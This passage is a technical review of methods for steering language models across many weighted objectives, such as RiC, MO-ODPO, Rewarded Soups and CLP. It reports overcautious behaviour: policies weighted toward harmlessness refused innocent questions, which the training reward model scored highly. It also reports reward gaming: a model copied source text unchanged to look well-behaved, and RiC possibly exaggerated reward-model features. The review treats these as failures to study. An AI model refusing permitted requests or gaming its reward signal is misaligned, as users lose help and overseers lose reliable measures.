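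A controlled sweep avoids this. It raises one weight t from 0 to 1 and divides the rest among the other objectives in fixed proportions. Let a be the reward on the swept objective and q the weighted average of the others, so that the best policy at t maximises ta + (1 − t)q. Suppose that moving to a higher value t′ changes these rewards by Δa and Δq. Because each policy is optimal at its own weighting,

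tΔa + (1 − t)Δq ≤ 0 and t′Δa + (1 − t′)Δq ≥ 0

Subtracting the first inequality from the second shows that Δa is at least Δq. If Δa were negative, Δq would be negative too, which would contradict the second inequality. So without a drift penalty, an optimal policy's reward on the swept objective never falls. Any fall in a sweep is a fault of the model or noise in the measurement.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues compute their ordering score by sweeping one weight at a time, with the others set to random values. They average the rank correlations over all objectives and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means an average correlation of zero. On one allocation problem with five objectives, a graph-based network reached more than four times the hypervolume of a plain one. However, its ordering score was 0.54, an average correlation of only 0.08, while the plain network scored 0.82.

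The number of test weightings in such sweeps grows linearly with m, so the sweeps remain practical with many objectives. Jiang, Wang and colleagues measured an ordering score of 0.89 with twenty objectives, equivalent to a correlation of 0.78. Their problem was deliberately simple, in that each objective depended on its own product and the objectives competed only for shared resources.

For language models, a high correlation also shows only that answers follow the reward model. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had a high weight. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a reward model kept out of training gave them low scores. A test that used only the training reward model would have counted the refusals as good control.

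### Side effects in language models

In recent evaluations of language models, researchers try to change several attributes at once and check what else changes. They mostly use instructions or interventions on a model's internal activations instead of trained weightings, but weight-conditioned models could show the same unintended changes.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length on scales from 0 to 1. Each request changed three of the four attributes and left the other alone. The main test had 2,048 requests, spread evenly over the possible goals so that rare combinations such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

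Their steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested and actual attributes of the text, and they split it into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects, and is the error at right angles to the request, divided by the size of the actual change. For example, suppose a user asks to raise reading difficulty from 0.3 to 0.6 and keep formality at 0.5, and the model returns a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.7. Miscalibration is 0.33, because difficulty fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.3 increase. Orthogonality is 0.71, because formality rose by 0.2 and the straight-line distance between the original and returned texts is 0.28.

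Llama-3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.72, about the same as in this example. Its median steering error was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random choices. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but had nearly as many side effects. Requests that ran against the usual link between attributes, such as asking for text that is harder to read but less formal, had a median error of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for requests that followed the link.

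Chang and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning on two attributes, using the steering error as a penalty. The average error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, but orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16. Before training, the model had kept its side effects low partly by copying the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, much as a policy that ignores its weights can have a small preference gap. After training, side effects were the same for requests that followed the usual link and requests that opposed it, mainly because they rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for the first kind and barely changed for the second, from 0.33 to 0.32.

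Other evaluations find similar interference. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) reports that control through prompts often worsens when a model must adjust two qualities together, even ones that should be separable. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steers models towards or away from up to five human values at set strengths. When two closely related values had opposite targets, the one with the positive target usually prevailed and pulled the other towards neutral.

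Side effects also appear in qualities that nobody asked to change. *SteeringSafety* (2025), which tests interventions on activations, found that the largest unintended shifts were in social behaviour and moral judgement, while reasoning changed little. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared methods that hit their target about equally often and found that some shifted related values unpredictably. Scoring only the target would rate these methods about equally.

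In a weight-conditioned model, raising one weight always lowers others, so some change on the other objectives is intended. A cleaner test is to shift weight between two objectives, keep the other weights fixed, and measure the rewards on those other objectives. The best policy might still change those rewards, so the results should be compared with those of policies trained separately at the same two weightings. Qualities with no reward function need separate checks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) covers fluency, general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

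### A test for twenty objectives

Eleven test weightings for two objectives, or thirteen for three, cover a small simplex reasonably well. With twenty objectives, weightings drawn uniformly cluster around broad mixtures. About 95% of them give any particular objective less than 15% of the weight, so testing on them provides almost no information about how well the policy serves a user who wants 80% harmlessness.

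Uniform draws also hide a model's failure to respond to its weights. Suppose a model ignores its weights and scores 0.8 on ten objectives and 0.4 on the other ten. Its weighted reward on uniform draws averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so it seems to serve everyone about equally. But its reward is 0.4 at half of the vertices, where all the weight is on a single objective.

A stratified test instead uses weightings from each kind of region and reports the results for each kind separately. The following plan is one way to size the test for twenty objectives.

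| Region | Example | Test weightings |
|---|---|---|
| Vertices | 100% on one objective | 20 |
| Pairs | 70/30 | 60 |
| Triples | 50/30/20 | 40 |
| Centre and nearby | 5% on each objective | 10 |
| Sweeps | one weight at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% | 100 |

With 200 prompts per weighting, this plan needs 46,000 answers, somewhat more than the roughly 34,000 that a MAESTRO training run on BeaverTails generates. The vertices complete the sweeps, and the pairs and triples test the sparse requests that users seem likely to make. The plan has far too few weightings to cover the simplex, so it can find failures but cannot rule them out.

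To test generalisation, a developer must also exclude whole regions of weightings from training, not just individual ones. With two objectives and 30,000 training weightings drawn uniformly, the nearest one to any test point is typically less than 0.0001 away in L1 distance, so success at an "unseen" weighting such as 35/65 is weak evidence of generalisation. Excluding everything between 30/70 and 50/50 would make 40/60 a real test, because the nearest training weighting would be 0.2 away.

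Twenty objectives form 190 pairs. One could train a model on 150 of them and test it on the other 40, after removing from the training data any broader mixtures that give substantial weight to both objectives of a held-out pair. A second model, trained for equally long on all 190 pairs, is the control. If both models do equally well on the 40 pairs, the first has generalised to them. If both do badly, the cause is something other than leaving out those pairs, such as the model's capacity. The held-out pairs should include objectives that conflict, because a model can serve two compatible objectives without learning to balance them.

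Policies trained separately at a few weightings then show how much more reward the conditioned model could have earned. A reasonable choice of weightings would be one vertex, one training pair, one held-out pair, one triple and the centre. Training these five policies would take about 46 GPU hours at the speed of Lee and colleagues' separate runs. A large shortfall only at the held-out pair would suggest that the conditioned model fails to generalise.

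## Writing the weights or target rewards into the prompt

The way a model receives the weights partly determines how well it handles a held-out weighting. The simplest way is to write numbers into the prompt, which requires no change to the network. These numbers can be either the weights or the scores that the answer should receive.

### Target scores in the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts target scores in the prompt. Its method, RiC, trains a model to write answers that earn the stated scores. RiC converts a user's weights into target scores only when the model is in use, so it never samples a weight vector during training. The method has four steps.

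1. Reward models score every response in an existing dataset on each objective. The program rescales each objective's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounds them to one decimal place, and writes them into the prompt after the user's question.
2. The model learns to reproduce each response from the question and the scores. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example texts without any reinforcement learning. Poor responses stay in the data because they teach the model what low scores look like.
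3. The model answers 20,000 prompts with ambitious targets, namely the maximum score on every objective except one and a random score on that one. The reward models score the answers, a filter removes weak ones, and the model trains on the rest, labelled with the scores they actually earned.
4. When a user supplies weights, a formula converts them into target scores for the prompt.

For m objectives, the formula is

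Rᵢ = Mᵢ if wᵢ ≥ 1/m

Rᵢ = Lᵢ + m·wᵢ·(Mᵢ − Lᵢ) if wᵢ < 1/m

where Rᵢ is the target for objective i, and Mᵢ and Lᵢ are the highest and lowest scores a prompt may request. After rescaling, these limits are about 4 and −4. With two objectives, a weighting of 80/20 becomes the target (4.0, −0.8), and 50/50 becomes (4.0, 4.0).

At 100/0 the target is (4.0, −4.0), so a weight of zero sets the target to the lowest possible score. In training on a weighted sum, an objective with zero weight would instead have no effect on the reward. The difference matters for harmlessness, and Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could set harmful targets.

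The formula adapts the solution of an optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be the target's position in its range, from 0 at Lᵢ to 1 at Mᵢ. The problem is to maximise the weighted sum of the zᵢ while keeping the sum of their p-th powers at or below 1, which forces a trade-off. For a finite p above 1, the solution is

zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / (w₁^(p/(p−1)) + … + w_m^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p)

As p grows, zᵢ approaches 1 for every non-zero weight, so the targets stop depending on the weights. Yang and colleagues therefore lower the targets of objectives with weights below 1/m, which gives the formula above. In their tests, this formula performed about as well as p = 2, and both beat the simple rule zᵢ = wᵢ. One weakness of the simple rule is that at 50/50 the target score is 0 on both objectives, which is only an average answer.

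### Which targets the data can support

RiC covers the combinations of scores that occur in its data. A weighting works reliably only if its target lies near some of those combinations, because otherwise the model has to extrapolate. Even with two objectives, Yang and colleagues found that scores in HH-RLHF cluster in the middle, with few responses near the front, where the targets lie. They added the third step to fill this gap.

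The share of possible score combinations that the training data can cover shrinks quickly as objectives are added. Scores from −4 to 4, rounded to one decimal place, can take 81 values. Two objectives have 6,561 possible combinations, and HH-RLHF has 160,000 responses, or about 24 per combination. Three objectives have 531,441 combinations, more than the number of responses, and twenty have about 10³⁸.

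A model doesn't need an exact match, but near matches also become rare as objectives are added. A target of 1 on every objective describes a good but not exceptional answer. If scores are independent and normally distributed, about 9,300 of the 160,000 responses lie within 0.5 of this target on both of two objectives. That number falls to about 130 with five objectives and 0.1 with ten.

The third step could produce more good examples, depending on which answers its filter keeps. RiC's filter, as Yang and colleagues describe it, keeps an answer if at least one score is above that objective's 70th percentile. A much stricter filter might keep only answers in the top 30% on every objective. The table shows the share of answers that each filter keeps when scores are independent and when they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

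| Objectives | Strict filter, independent | Strict filter, correlated | RiC's filter, independent | RiC's filter, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 16% | 51% | 44% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 10% | 66% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 2.3% | 97% | 75% |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁹% | 1.0% | 99.9% | 84% |

With ten independent objectives, a strict filter that keeps only answers in the top 30% on every objective would pass about six in a million, so 20,000 new answers would probably yield none. RiC's filter, by contrast, removes almost nothing. Both effects are weaker when the objectives are positively correlated. When objectives conflict, answers that score well on all of them are even rarer than when objectives are independent. Lee and colleagues measured a rank correlation of about −0.65 between harmlessness and helpfulness. If those scores are jointly normal, only about 1.6% of answers reach the top 30% on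 both, compared with 9% for independent scores.

A filter that removes little may do little harm. In a two-objective experiment by Yang and colleagues, training on new answers without the filter gave most of the improvement, and adding the filter helped only slightly. A more serious problem is that the third step trains on the wrong targets when there are more than two objectives. With two, its targets always have at least one score at the maximum, as do those the formula produces. With three, the formula turns a weighting of 80/10/10 into (4.0, −1.6, −1.6), but the third step never uses targets with two scores below the maximum.

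The formula also loses information as m grows. With twenty objectives, every weight of at least 5% maps to the maximum. A user who wants 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness gets a target of 4 on both and −4 on the other eighteen, and so does a user who wants the reverse. The version with p = 2 gives these two users different targets but fails for a user who wants all twenty objectives to count equally. Each zᵢ is then 1/√20, or 0.22, which sets the target for every objective at −2.2, far below average.

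The method also had trouble with positively correlated rewards. Yang and colleagues tried two reward models trained on similar data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and found no clear front. They suggest that the model learned the correlation and focused mainly on one reward. The data would encourage this because they contain few examples of the unequal scores that extreme weightings call for. If the scores are jointly normal, only about 0.2% of responses score at least 1 on the first reward and at most −1 on the second, compared with 2.5% for independent scores.

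### RiC's own results and the 2026 retest

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries, mostly with two objectives at a time. RiC produced better fronts than Rewarded Soups and than models trained separately at five weightings. On summaries, part of the advantage probably came from RiC's starting point. RiC starts from the original model, which was already faithful to the posts, and its prompts can specify high faithfulness. The other methods start from a model that had lost some of this faithfulness during initial fine-tuning.

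RiC was also tested on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together. At 13 weightings, it came closer to the best trade-offs than Rewarded Soups did. It was compared with direct training on the weighted sum only at equal weights, where RiC gave the more balanced result. In a test on image generation, RiC let users trade the beauty of an image against how far its file could be compressed.

With two rounds of the third step, the method took 153 GPU hours, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for the five separate models.

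In October 2026, Lee and colleagues retested RiC in their comparison with MAESTRO, using the original work's base model and numbers of training steps. RiC had the lowest worst-case reward on both BeaverTails pairs, but the second-highest on summarisation, where it also had the smallest preference gap.

On BeaverTails, RiC also lost its compute advantage over Rewarded Soups. The smaller dataset is a likely reason. The reinforcement learning methods make one pass through the prompts, so they need less training on BeaverTails, which has about 30,000 prompts, than on HH-RLHF, which has about 160,000. RiC trains for the same number of steps on both.

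RiC also fell far behind the reinforcement learning methods on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails when scored by reward models not used in training. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce the behaviour of particular reward models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the other methods also trained against those reward models and held up better. RiC's extreme targets are another possible cause. A prompt that requests a score of 4 may lead the model to exaggerate whatever features the reward model scores highly.

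Researchers with a competing method ran the retest, but other groups also report that RiC performs worse than their own methods. Gupta and colleagues found that RiC's front was competitive at first but did not improve with further training.

### Weights as text, trained on pairs

Gupta and colleagues' method, MO-ODPO, draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, rounds them to one decimal place, and lists them in the prompt before the user's question, for example as helpfulness 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3. The model writes two answers to this prompt. The reward models score both answers without the weights in their input, and the answer with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one.

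The update uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to a fixed starting model. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the other and π₀ for the starting model, the loss is

−log σ(β·log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β·log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)))

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss holds the model to its starting point. The probabilities are those given the prompt with its weights. Leaving the weights out of the starting model's prompt did not change the results. In this setting, at least, it made little difference whether the reference policy saw the weights.

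The loss uses only the preference label, so the size of the difference between two answers has no effect. The weights affect training only when they change which answer wins. If one answer is better on every objective, it wins at every weighting, and the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair.

The scale of the rewards matters for the same reason. Suppose one answer is ahead by 0.2 on harmlessness and the other by 2 on helpfulness. Even with 90% of the weight on harmlessness, the second answer scores higher overall, because its weighted lead is 0.2 and the first answer's is 0.18. Gupta and colleagues therefore rescale every reward to a range of roughly 0 to 1, which requires knowing each reward's limits in advance.

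The MO-ODPO experiments trained Google's PaLM 2 models for helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, with α = 1.0, and for quality and factual consistency on Reddit summaries, with α = 0.7. MO-ODPO's front was better throughout than those of RiC, Rewarded Soups and a reinforcement learning method that used the same prompt format, except when the Rewarded Soups specialists also trained with DPO. That version of Rewarded Soups reached higher scores on each single objective and covered a wider range, but gave worse trade-offs in between.

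Gupta and colleagues did not test the model on unseen weightings. With two objectives, rounding to one decimal place leaves eleven possible weightings, and they evaluated the model at the same eleven. With twenty objectives, rounding would also lose much of the information, because about twelve of the twenty weights in a uniform draw are below 0.05 and would round to zero.

### A failed reproduction

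Lee and colleagues could not reproduce MO-ODPO's spread-out front. They reimplemented the method on LLaMA-2-7B, rescaled the rewards, and tried several learning rates and values of α and β, but the model gave nearly the same trade-off at every weighting. Training for up to four passes improved the rewards slightly but did not spread out the front.

Lee and colleagues trace the failure to the labels. If the starting model's two answers hardly differ on one of the objectives, the same answer wins whatever the weights, so the model never learns to respond to them. Gupta and colleagues also trained for longer than the reproduction did, on what Lee and colleagues describe as a larger model, and updated all its parameters. The reproduction used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to their own setting rather than to the method.

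Two facts complicate this explanation. Gupta and colleagues also obtained a good front with a smaller PaLM 2 model, so model size alone may not be decisive. The harmlessness and helpfulness reward models also disagreed on about 74% of the answer pairs that Lee and colleagues examined. If that figure also holds for two answers to the same prompt, the weights could have changed the winner in most pairs. The missing information about how large the differences were may then have mattered more than a shortage of useful pairs. An experiment that changed only the loss and kept the same prompts and model would help settle this.

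### One Model for All

He and colleagues also put the weights before the user's question, with a marker for each objective, but train with PPO. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), draws from a fixed list of eleven weightings for two objectives. It maximises

c₁ · (weighted PPO objective) − c₂ · max(0, D − 0.1)

where D is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are non-negative and sum to 1. The program recalculates them during training, looking for a direction that improves both terms. Doing this exactly would take several costly passes through the network, so it uses an approximation that needs only the rewards and PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each answer was.

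In a weighted sum, weights of 70/30 set how much each reward counts. With the second term, they also set the target proportions of the rewards.

In a small game, an agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood, and earns a total reward of about 100 however it splits the time. The Pareto front is therefore a straight line, and a weighted sum favours only fishing or only gathering at every weighting except 50/50. Agents trained separately on weighted sums tended towards one activity, while a single MOC agent produced nine different splits, each close to the requested proportions.

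Comparing rewards with weights depends on how both are scaled. He and colleagues rescale each reward to an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At 50/50, the second term therefore pulls both rewards towards 0.5, one standard deviation below average. With twenty equal weights and the same rescaling, it would pull every reward towards 0.05, which is 1.9 standard deviations below average. The first term pushes the other way, and the two terms conflict more as the number of objectives grows. He and colleagues say that the method also handles more than two objectives, but a developer with twenty would probably need to choose a new scale.

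In the main experiments, which use Llama-2-7B and two objectives, MOC's hypervolume for humour and helpfulness was 14.2, compared with 6.7 for RiC and 6.8 for five separately trained models. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 10.2 for MOC, 9.3 for RiC and 9.0 for the separate models. MOC's large lead on humour and helpfulness suggests that the separate models fell well short of the best achievable rewards.

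He and colleagues then tested weightings outside the training list. They drew four groups of random whole-percentage weights and used each group with two pairs of objectives. In all eight cases, MOC's balance between the two rewards followed the order of the weights perfectly, and its hypervolume was higher than RiC's. RiC made ordering errors in five cases.

They report no obvious loss of quality at the new weightings. However, they caution against comparing these hypervolumes with those at the trained weightings, so the evidence for this claim is the ordering and the plotted fronts.

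The test is also easy, because the trained weightings are ten percentage points apart and each new weighting was within an L1 distance of 0.1 of a trained one. He and colleagues argue that any new weighting must be an interpolation, because the training list includes the vertices and every weight vector is a weighted average of vertices. This is true for any number of objectives, but a new weighting can still be far from every trained one. With twenty objectives, every new weighting would be an interpolation for a model trained only at the vertices, even though the centre is an L1 distance of 1.9 from each vertex.

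### Naming different objectives

MAESTRO's prompt names its objectives in ordinary words, so a user can name one that the model was not trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prefix, asking for humour and helpfulness instead. They also tested the reverse, and the model traced most of a front in both cases. Given the same prompts, the starting model barely changed its answers, while the trained model covered a range of rewards four to five times as wide. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to act on a stated preference, and did not just learn a mapping for two objectives.

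The result is encouraging for developers with too many objectives to train on every combination, but it may have a simpler explanation. Both pairs include helpfulness. The prompt describes helpfulness as thorough, detailed answers and humour as brief, casual ones, and the humour reward model gives short replies higher scores. A model that had learned only to write less when the helpfulness percentage fell would therefore also score higher on humour. A stronger test would use two pairs with no objective in common and control for answer length.

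The descriptions of the objectives also help. When Lee and colleagues trained with the percentages but without the descriptions, the front lost coverage at its extremes, most of all for humour and helpfulness. This might be because the language model can infer little from the word "humour" alone about what this reward model scores highly.

### A prefix of twenty percentages

The starting model's weak response suggests that a model does not automatically turn percentages into behaviour. That model was a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B from 2023, and a more capable one may respond better without special training. But even a more capable model has to learn from training how much helpfulness 20% should produce, because the right amount depends on the reward models and on which answers are possible.

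With twenty objectives, the prefix has to carry much more information, since whole percentages allow about 5 × 10²¹ different prefixes. Whole percentages are precise enough here, because rounding to them never moves the weighting more than 0.1 in L1 distance. Rounding the weights to one decimal place, as in MO-ODPO, allows an error of up to 1.0. With 89 criteria, even whole percentages can be off by 0.44.

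The prefix also gets long with many objectives. Lee and colleagues describe each objective in roughly ten words, so twenty objectives would need about 200 words of description as well as the percentages. They suggest that a longer user prompt already weakens the prefix's influence on the answer, and that training against the reward keeps the prefix effective.

Each number in the prompt also affects the reward less when there are more objectives. In a simple example, a model chooses between two answers whose score differences on each objective are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. With two objectives, doubling one weight from 50% to 100% changes which answer is better in 25% of pairs. With twenty, doubling one weight from 5% to 10%, and shrinking the others to fit, changes it in only about 7%. A model that ignores the change still gets 97.5% of the reward it could gain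 by choosing well, compared with 71% in the two-objective case. Training therefore does little to teach the model to read each of twenty numbers accurately.

Two simple tests can show whether the percentages in the prompt affect a model's output. The first lists the same objectives and percentages in a different order, which should leave the average scores unchanged because the request is the same. The second swaps the percentages of two conflicting objectives, which should shift the scores to match. A developer can also shuffle the order throughout training so that the model must associate each percentage with the objective's name rather than its place in the list.

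## Building the weights into the model's parameters

A model that reads twenty percentages in its prompt has to learn what each one means. Developers can avoid this by putting the weights into the arithmetic that produces the model's parameters. A weight of 20% then multiplies a particular set of numbers by 0.2, whatever the prompt contains. Developers have to decide in advance how the parameters vary with the weights, and they usually choose a weighted sum. If good policies vary that way, training at a few weightings determines the behaviour at all the others, so developers do not need to cover the simplex densely.

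### Averaging one specialist per objective

The simplest version comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. They train one specialist per objective, all from the same pretrained model, and average the specialists' parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_mθ_m

where θᵢ is the full list of parameters of the i-th specialist. Suppose the objectives are harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and a user asks for 50/30/20. If one parameter is 0.10 in the harmlessness specialist, 0.40 in the helpfulness specialist and −0.20 in the humour specialist, its value in the averaged model is 0.05 + 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.13. The program does this for every parameter and then runs a single model, so an answer costs no more than one from a specialist.

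Storage therefore grows with the number of objectives, not with the size of a cover. Adding an objective takes one more training run, and the existing specialists can still be used.

Using averaged models for preference weights between the vertices relies on two working hypotheses. The first, linear mode connectivity, is that the averaged model scores at least as high on each objective as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. The second is that the averaged models together trace the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and satisfy a further condition on their curvature. They justify this simplification by noting that specialists trained from one pretrained model stay close together. The first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

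The first hypothesis alone guarantees little. Take three specialists with these invented scores.

| Specialist | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Humour | Weighted score at 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Humour | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Under the hypothesis, the averaged model scores at least 0.62 on harmlessness, 0.48 on helpfulness and 0.37 on humour, for a weighted score of at least 0.53. The harmlessness specialist alone has a weighted score of 0.58. The guaranteed minimum equals the expected score from picking a specialist at random with the weights as probabilities, so it can't exceed the best specialist's score.

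The guarantee gets weaker with more objectives. If each of twenty specialists scores 1 on its own objective and 0.3 on the others, the guaranteed score at equal weights is 0.335, while the upper bound that convexity gives from the vertices is 1. Experiments are needed to determine whether averaging works well in that range.

The experiments with two objectives are encouraging. Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B specialists to summarise news and Reddit posts, and compared the averaged models with models trained separately on weighted sums of the objectives. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. The averaged models scored 0.367 on news and 1.176 on Reddit, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for the separately trained models.

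With more than two objectives, the experiments covered only equal averages of the specialist models' parameters. The chat assistant experiment used four reward models, but all four score whether an answer is adequate, so they may conflict little. In image captioning, an average of five specialists beat the starting model on every metric except the one that model had been optimised for. In locating objects in pictures, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects, the equal average only matched the starting model's performance.

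The coefficients can differ from the user's weights. Rame and colleagues also describe drawing many sets of coefficients uniformly from the simplex and keeping the set that scores best on validation examples. For two captioning metrics, both this search and using the user's weights directly came close to the best average. With twenty objectives, the search would rarely try coefficients concentrated on a few objectives, because almost every uniform draw is a broad mixture.

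### Specialists trained on mixtures

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example in which averaging misses the best compromise. A model has only two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their equal-weight average is (2, 0). The best point for 50/50 weights is (2, −0.6), which is closer to the second specialist in y because the second reward falls four times as fast in that direction. The weighted reward is −2.6 at the best point and −3.5 at the average. If all the rewards had the same curvature, averaging would give exactly the best point for any number of objectives. A plain average can't correct for differences in curvature because it uses only the user's weights, which don't include that information.

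Xie and colleagues therefore train their starting models, called backbones, on mixtures of the rewards. Each backbone gives a weight β to one objective and splits the rest equally among the others. With three objectives and β = 0.6, the backbones use weights of 60/20/20, 20/60/20 and 20/20/60. The program then solves for the coefficients that combine these mixtures into the user's weights. In the example, averaging the backbones trained at 60/40 and 40/60 gives about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point for 50/50.

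The results depend on β. To serve a user who wants only the first objective, a program with β = 0.6 has to take three times the first backbone minus twice the second, which extrapolates well beyond both. The table gives the weighted reward lost in the two-parameter example. Setting β = 1 gives Rewarded Soups.

| β | Loss at 50/50 | Loss at 100/0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
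| 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.87 |

Lowering β improves the centre and worsens the vertex. Xie and colleagues also warn that small values make the backbones too alike, which weakens the linear connection between them and makes the merged models harder to control. They restrict β to values between 0.5 and 1 and choose among a few candidates by training backbones briefly with each.

That range suits two objectives better than twenty. With two objectives, a backbone at β = 0.6 is 0.2 from the equal weighting in L1 distance. With twenty, any backbone with β above 0.5 is more than 0.9 away, so the equal weighting is again far from anything the developer trained.

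In the tests by Lee and colleagues, training on mixtures paid off on both conversational tasks, where Bone Soups beat Rewarded Soups.

### When the best compromise is a new behaviour

Averaging the specialists' parameters can miss the best compromise. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt with three possible answers. The first scores 1 and 0 on the two objectives, the second 0 and 1, and the third 0.75 on both. The third answer is best when the objectives are weighted equally, but neither specialist gives it if trained without a drift penalty. In their experiment on this problem, averaging the specialists' parameters did not produce the best policy.

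With a KL penalty, there is a form of linearity that holds exactly. The formula for the tilted distribution implies that

log π_w(y | x) = w₁ log π₁(y | x) + … + w_m log π_m(y | x) + a constant

where πᵢ is the optimal policy for objective i alone and the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β now the penalty strength, set at 0.2, and a reference policy that gives the three answers equal probability, each specialist gives the third answer 22% of the time. Mixing their log-probabilities equally raises this to 64%, which is the optimum. The identity holds for any number of objectives, so in principle m specialists determine the best policy at every weighting.

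This exactness is hard to use. At β = 0.01 each specialist gives the third answer about once in 70 billion tries, so the answer would never appear in a training run and the model could not learn its probability accurately. For two objectives, Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability that matters. Mixing log-probabilities also means running every specialist for every piece of text, so answers take about twenty times as much computation with twenty objectives. Multi-Objective Decoding, which Lee and colleagues review, requires this extra computation. It also mixes predictions one piece of text at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole answers.

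Wang and colleagues' method, CLP, still averages parameters, but it trains the averaged model. The model stores m versions of some of its parameters and one shared version of the rest. For each batch, the program draws a weight vector, uses it to average the m versions, generates answers with the resulting model, and updates the versions to raise the weighted reward. Each version changes in proportion to its objective's weight, so a version with zero weight stays the same. This training can find the third answer in the example because it rewards the averaged model directly.

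They tried three choices of which parameters to store m times: all of them, only the attention layers, or only the final layer. The attention-only version performed nearly as well as the full version with about 20% of the extra memory. The final-layer version was much less responsive to the preference weights. It is the only version in which averaging parameters is the same as averaging the scores behind the model's next-word probabilities, but changing only the final layer may leave the model too little room to change its behaviour.

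The main experiments trained a 220-million-parameter model to summarise news articles, with rewards for factual consistency, overlap with a reference summary and general quality. CLP trained for 30,000 steps and the three specialists for Rewarded Soups trained for 10,000 each, so both methods used the same total number of steps. Wang and colleagues compared them at 13 weightings. Rewarded Soups did better at the three vertices, where it uses a specialist, but full CLP did consistently better at the intermediate weightings.

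### CLP against prompt conditioning

The same experiments included a model that received the weights in its prompt and trained on the same sampled weightings. With two rewards, its Pareto front was about as good as CLP's but much shorter, so it offered users a narrower range of trade-offs. CLP responded clearly to the weights after 10,000 steps, while the prompted model took 60,000 and still had a narrower range at 90,000. Putting the weights in CLP's prompt as well made little difference.

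Wang and colleagues also had a Gemini model compare summaries of 2,000 articles at weightings of 80/20 and 20/80. The full version of CLP had a win rate 11.6 percentage points higher than prompting and 4.9 points higher than Rewarded Soups. The attention version's margins were 16.5 and 9.5 points.

CLP's advantage over prompting may be largest in small models, which are poor at acting on numbers in a prompt. At 60 million parameters, the prompted model gave the same trade-off at every weighting, but at 770 million its trade-offs were much better spread. Lee and colleagues' prompt-based policy, which has seven billion parameters, covers a wide range of trade-offs.

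CLP was also less sensitive than the prompted model to how training draws the weights. On the news task, CLP's fronts were broadly the same for Dir(0.3) and Dir(1), while the prompted model's changed noticeably. A larger test, with a three-billion-parameter policy, showed a possible trade-off at smaller α between easier steering and a slightly worse front. Wang and colleagues recommend Dir(1) as the default and warn that large values of α can make a model stop responding to the weights. These tests used two rewards, so Dir(1) may not suit training with twenty rewards.

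### Weights as singular values

Storing m versions of a large model's attention layers is still expensive when m is twenty. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, reduce the cost to one small component per objective in each weight matrix. They build on LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a learned matrix of low rank. A low-rank matrix is a sum of a few simple components, each the product of a column and a row of numbers. A singular value sets the strength of each component. In Panacea, some of the singular values are ordinary learned numbers, and the others are the user's weights:

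W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_ku_kv_kᵀ + s(w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + w_ma_mb_mᵀ)

The first k components are the same at every weighting. In the last bracket, aᵢ and bᵢ belong to objective i, and the weight wᵢ multiplies them directly. The model learns all the columns and rows, the values σ₁ to σ_k, and the scale s, which differs for each matrix.

The scale is necessary because the learned singular values usually lay between 0.01 and 0.00001, far below typical weights. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the scale with a fixed number, every value they tried between 1 and 0.00001 gave a much worse front.

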